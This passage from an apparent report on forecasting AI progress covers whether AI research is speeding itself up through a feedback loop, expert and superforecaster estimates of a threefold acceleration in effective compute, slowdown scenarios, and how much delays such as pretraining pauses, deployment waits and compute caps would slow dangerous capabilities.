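Most of Todd's misses can be explained without a feedback loop. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old and new trends. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. If a loop had kept strengthening, forecasts based on the new trend should soon have fallen short as well. Less than a year of later forecasts is too little to rule out a strengthening loop, and Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

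His second mistake was to think in percentage points. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test doubles the score, just as a rise from 10 to 20 does. Near the top of the scale, the odds of solving a problem are a better measure. FrontierMath scores of 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent nine months later fit odds that grow 2.9-fold every quarter. At that rate, the quarterly scores from mid-2025 would be 8, 19, 40, 66, 85 and 94 per cent. The gains rise from 11 points to 26 and then fall to 9, even though the odds grow at a constant rate.

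The way a forecast's error grows can distinguish a steeper trend from continuing acceleration. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every seven months. In one case it really doubles every four months. In the other, its growth rate starts where the forecaster expects and rises by the same amount each month:

| Months after the forecast | Result divided by forecast, steeper trend | Result divided by forecast, rising growth rate |
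|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 18 | 3.8 | 55 |

The logarithm of the error grows in proportion to time in the first case and to the square of time in the second.

To attribute a rising growth rate to a feedback loop, a forecaster would also have to show that progress has been faster than the growth in people and chips, and that it has sped up most in the kinds of research where AI does most of the work. Revenue is particularly weak evidence for a loop in AI research, because sales can jump when a product becomes good enough to use, even if research is no faster.

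### The chance of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether growth in effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would accelerate. The respondents estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

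This test is hard to meet. If training computation grew fourfold a year in the earlier period and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, or about 3 million-fold over six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 1,728-fold a year. Both groups thought physical computing was unlikely to grow faster than before. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 432-fold a year, a continuous growth rate 5.5 times the earlier one.

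The forecasters also gave conditional forecasts, which assume that another event happens first. On the assumption that AI outperforms people on month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5 per cent. High scores on day-long research tasks would not have changed either group's view much, because many forecasters already expected them. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. Experts gave each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling in a year, a median probability above 18 per cent, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent.

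METR calls these results only suggestive because the sample was small and some participants seem to have understood the question differently. Repeating the survey with AI forecasters, which match the best people on ordinary questions, would now be cheap. Whether they are equally good at conditional questions is still unknown, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

Several developments since 2025 make a threefold acceleration more likely. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled from its 2024–25 level. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer. OpenAI's chief scientist has published a graph of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the past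 year of that graph as a remarkable acceleration.

The comparison with Anthropic depends on the starting period. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024, doubling that pace gives a threefold acceleration. But METR measured one company's progress on well-specified tasks, not effective compute. The two years must also begin by January 2027. If progress in 2027 were only twice as fast as in the earlier period, progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast. Both medians now look somewhat low, but a threefold acceleration lasting two years still seems less likely than not.

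The experts gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8%. If it happens, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by 2.5 to 1 (20/8). If it does not, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.15 to 1 (92/80).

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Forecasters can also run the loop backwards, by asking what happens when an input grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for computing power. Their argument has three steps:

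1. Time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve only through experiments, so in steady growth algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of computing power for experiments.
3. Training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research computing.

One paper concludes that growth in AI's time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power, because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving growth in computing power would therefore halve growth in the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

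A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings they need come after it. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a milestone two doublings away is delayed by 14 months, and a milestone six doublings away is delayed by 42 months.

To test the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training computation in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, but levelled off slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

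The second step matters more because it assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing chips, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving growth in computing power still reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent. That version also leaves out AI researchers. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. If AI labour can replace some experiments, the delays will be shorter.

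The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated the effect of a much smaller slowdown. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although that estimate is probably slightly too low.

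Both can be right, because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors. The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the improved algorithms when training begins. It mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6 per cent faster, the loss is 0.06 × 42 days, or about 2.5 days of research.

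Restrictions that affect every round of the loop have much larger effects in the group's models:

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
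| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

Anthropic is experimenting with the 14-day wait. The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods have more lasting benefits.

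Probably no one will be able to check the estimate of two to three days. Even if the delay held Anthropic back by the full six weeks, its time horizon would be only about 20 per cent shorter, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. That difference would be hard to detect, because the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon spanned a factor of 12.

### What to watch

AI companies hold the most useful missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computation they used to train models built since 2024, the shares of research spending that go to people, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask for total research spending with a matching price index, since computing gets cheaper while wages do not.

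Companies may have reasons to present these figures selectively. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check regular reports of how companies use their computing power. Public contests are another source. In April 2026, METR sorted improvements in the NanoGPT training contest into human and AI contributions.

| What to measure | Who publishes it | Evidence for acceleration | Evidence against |
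|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency compared with research effort | Epoch AI estimates efficiency; companies do not publish full data on effort | Efficiency grows faster while human effort and chips grow no faster | Efficiency grows no faster despite more effort |
| Gain in research effort per capability point | No one directly; METR and Anthropic survey staff | Above 15%, or 7% if efficiency already grows tenfold a year | Stays below 7% |
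| AI labour's share of research spending | No one yet | Share and pace of progress rise together | Share rises but progress does not speed up |
| NanoGPT improvements by new agents | METR | Each new agent finds large gains in the best existing code | New agents stop where older ones did |
| Capability scores | Epoch AI, Anthropic | Growth keeps rising for several years, beyond what extra computation explains | One step up to a new steady rate |
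| AI chip sales and performance per dollar | Epoch AI | Sales grow more than 2.5-fold a year as performance per dollar improves faster | Growth slows as spending levels off |
| US output per hour | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Growth above 4% a year for several years | Growth stays near 2% despite heavy use of AI |
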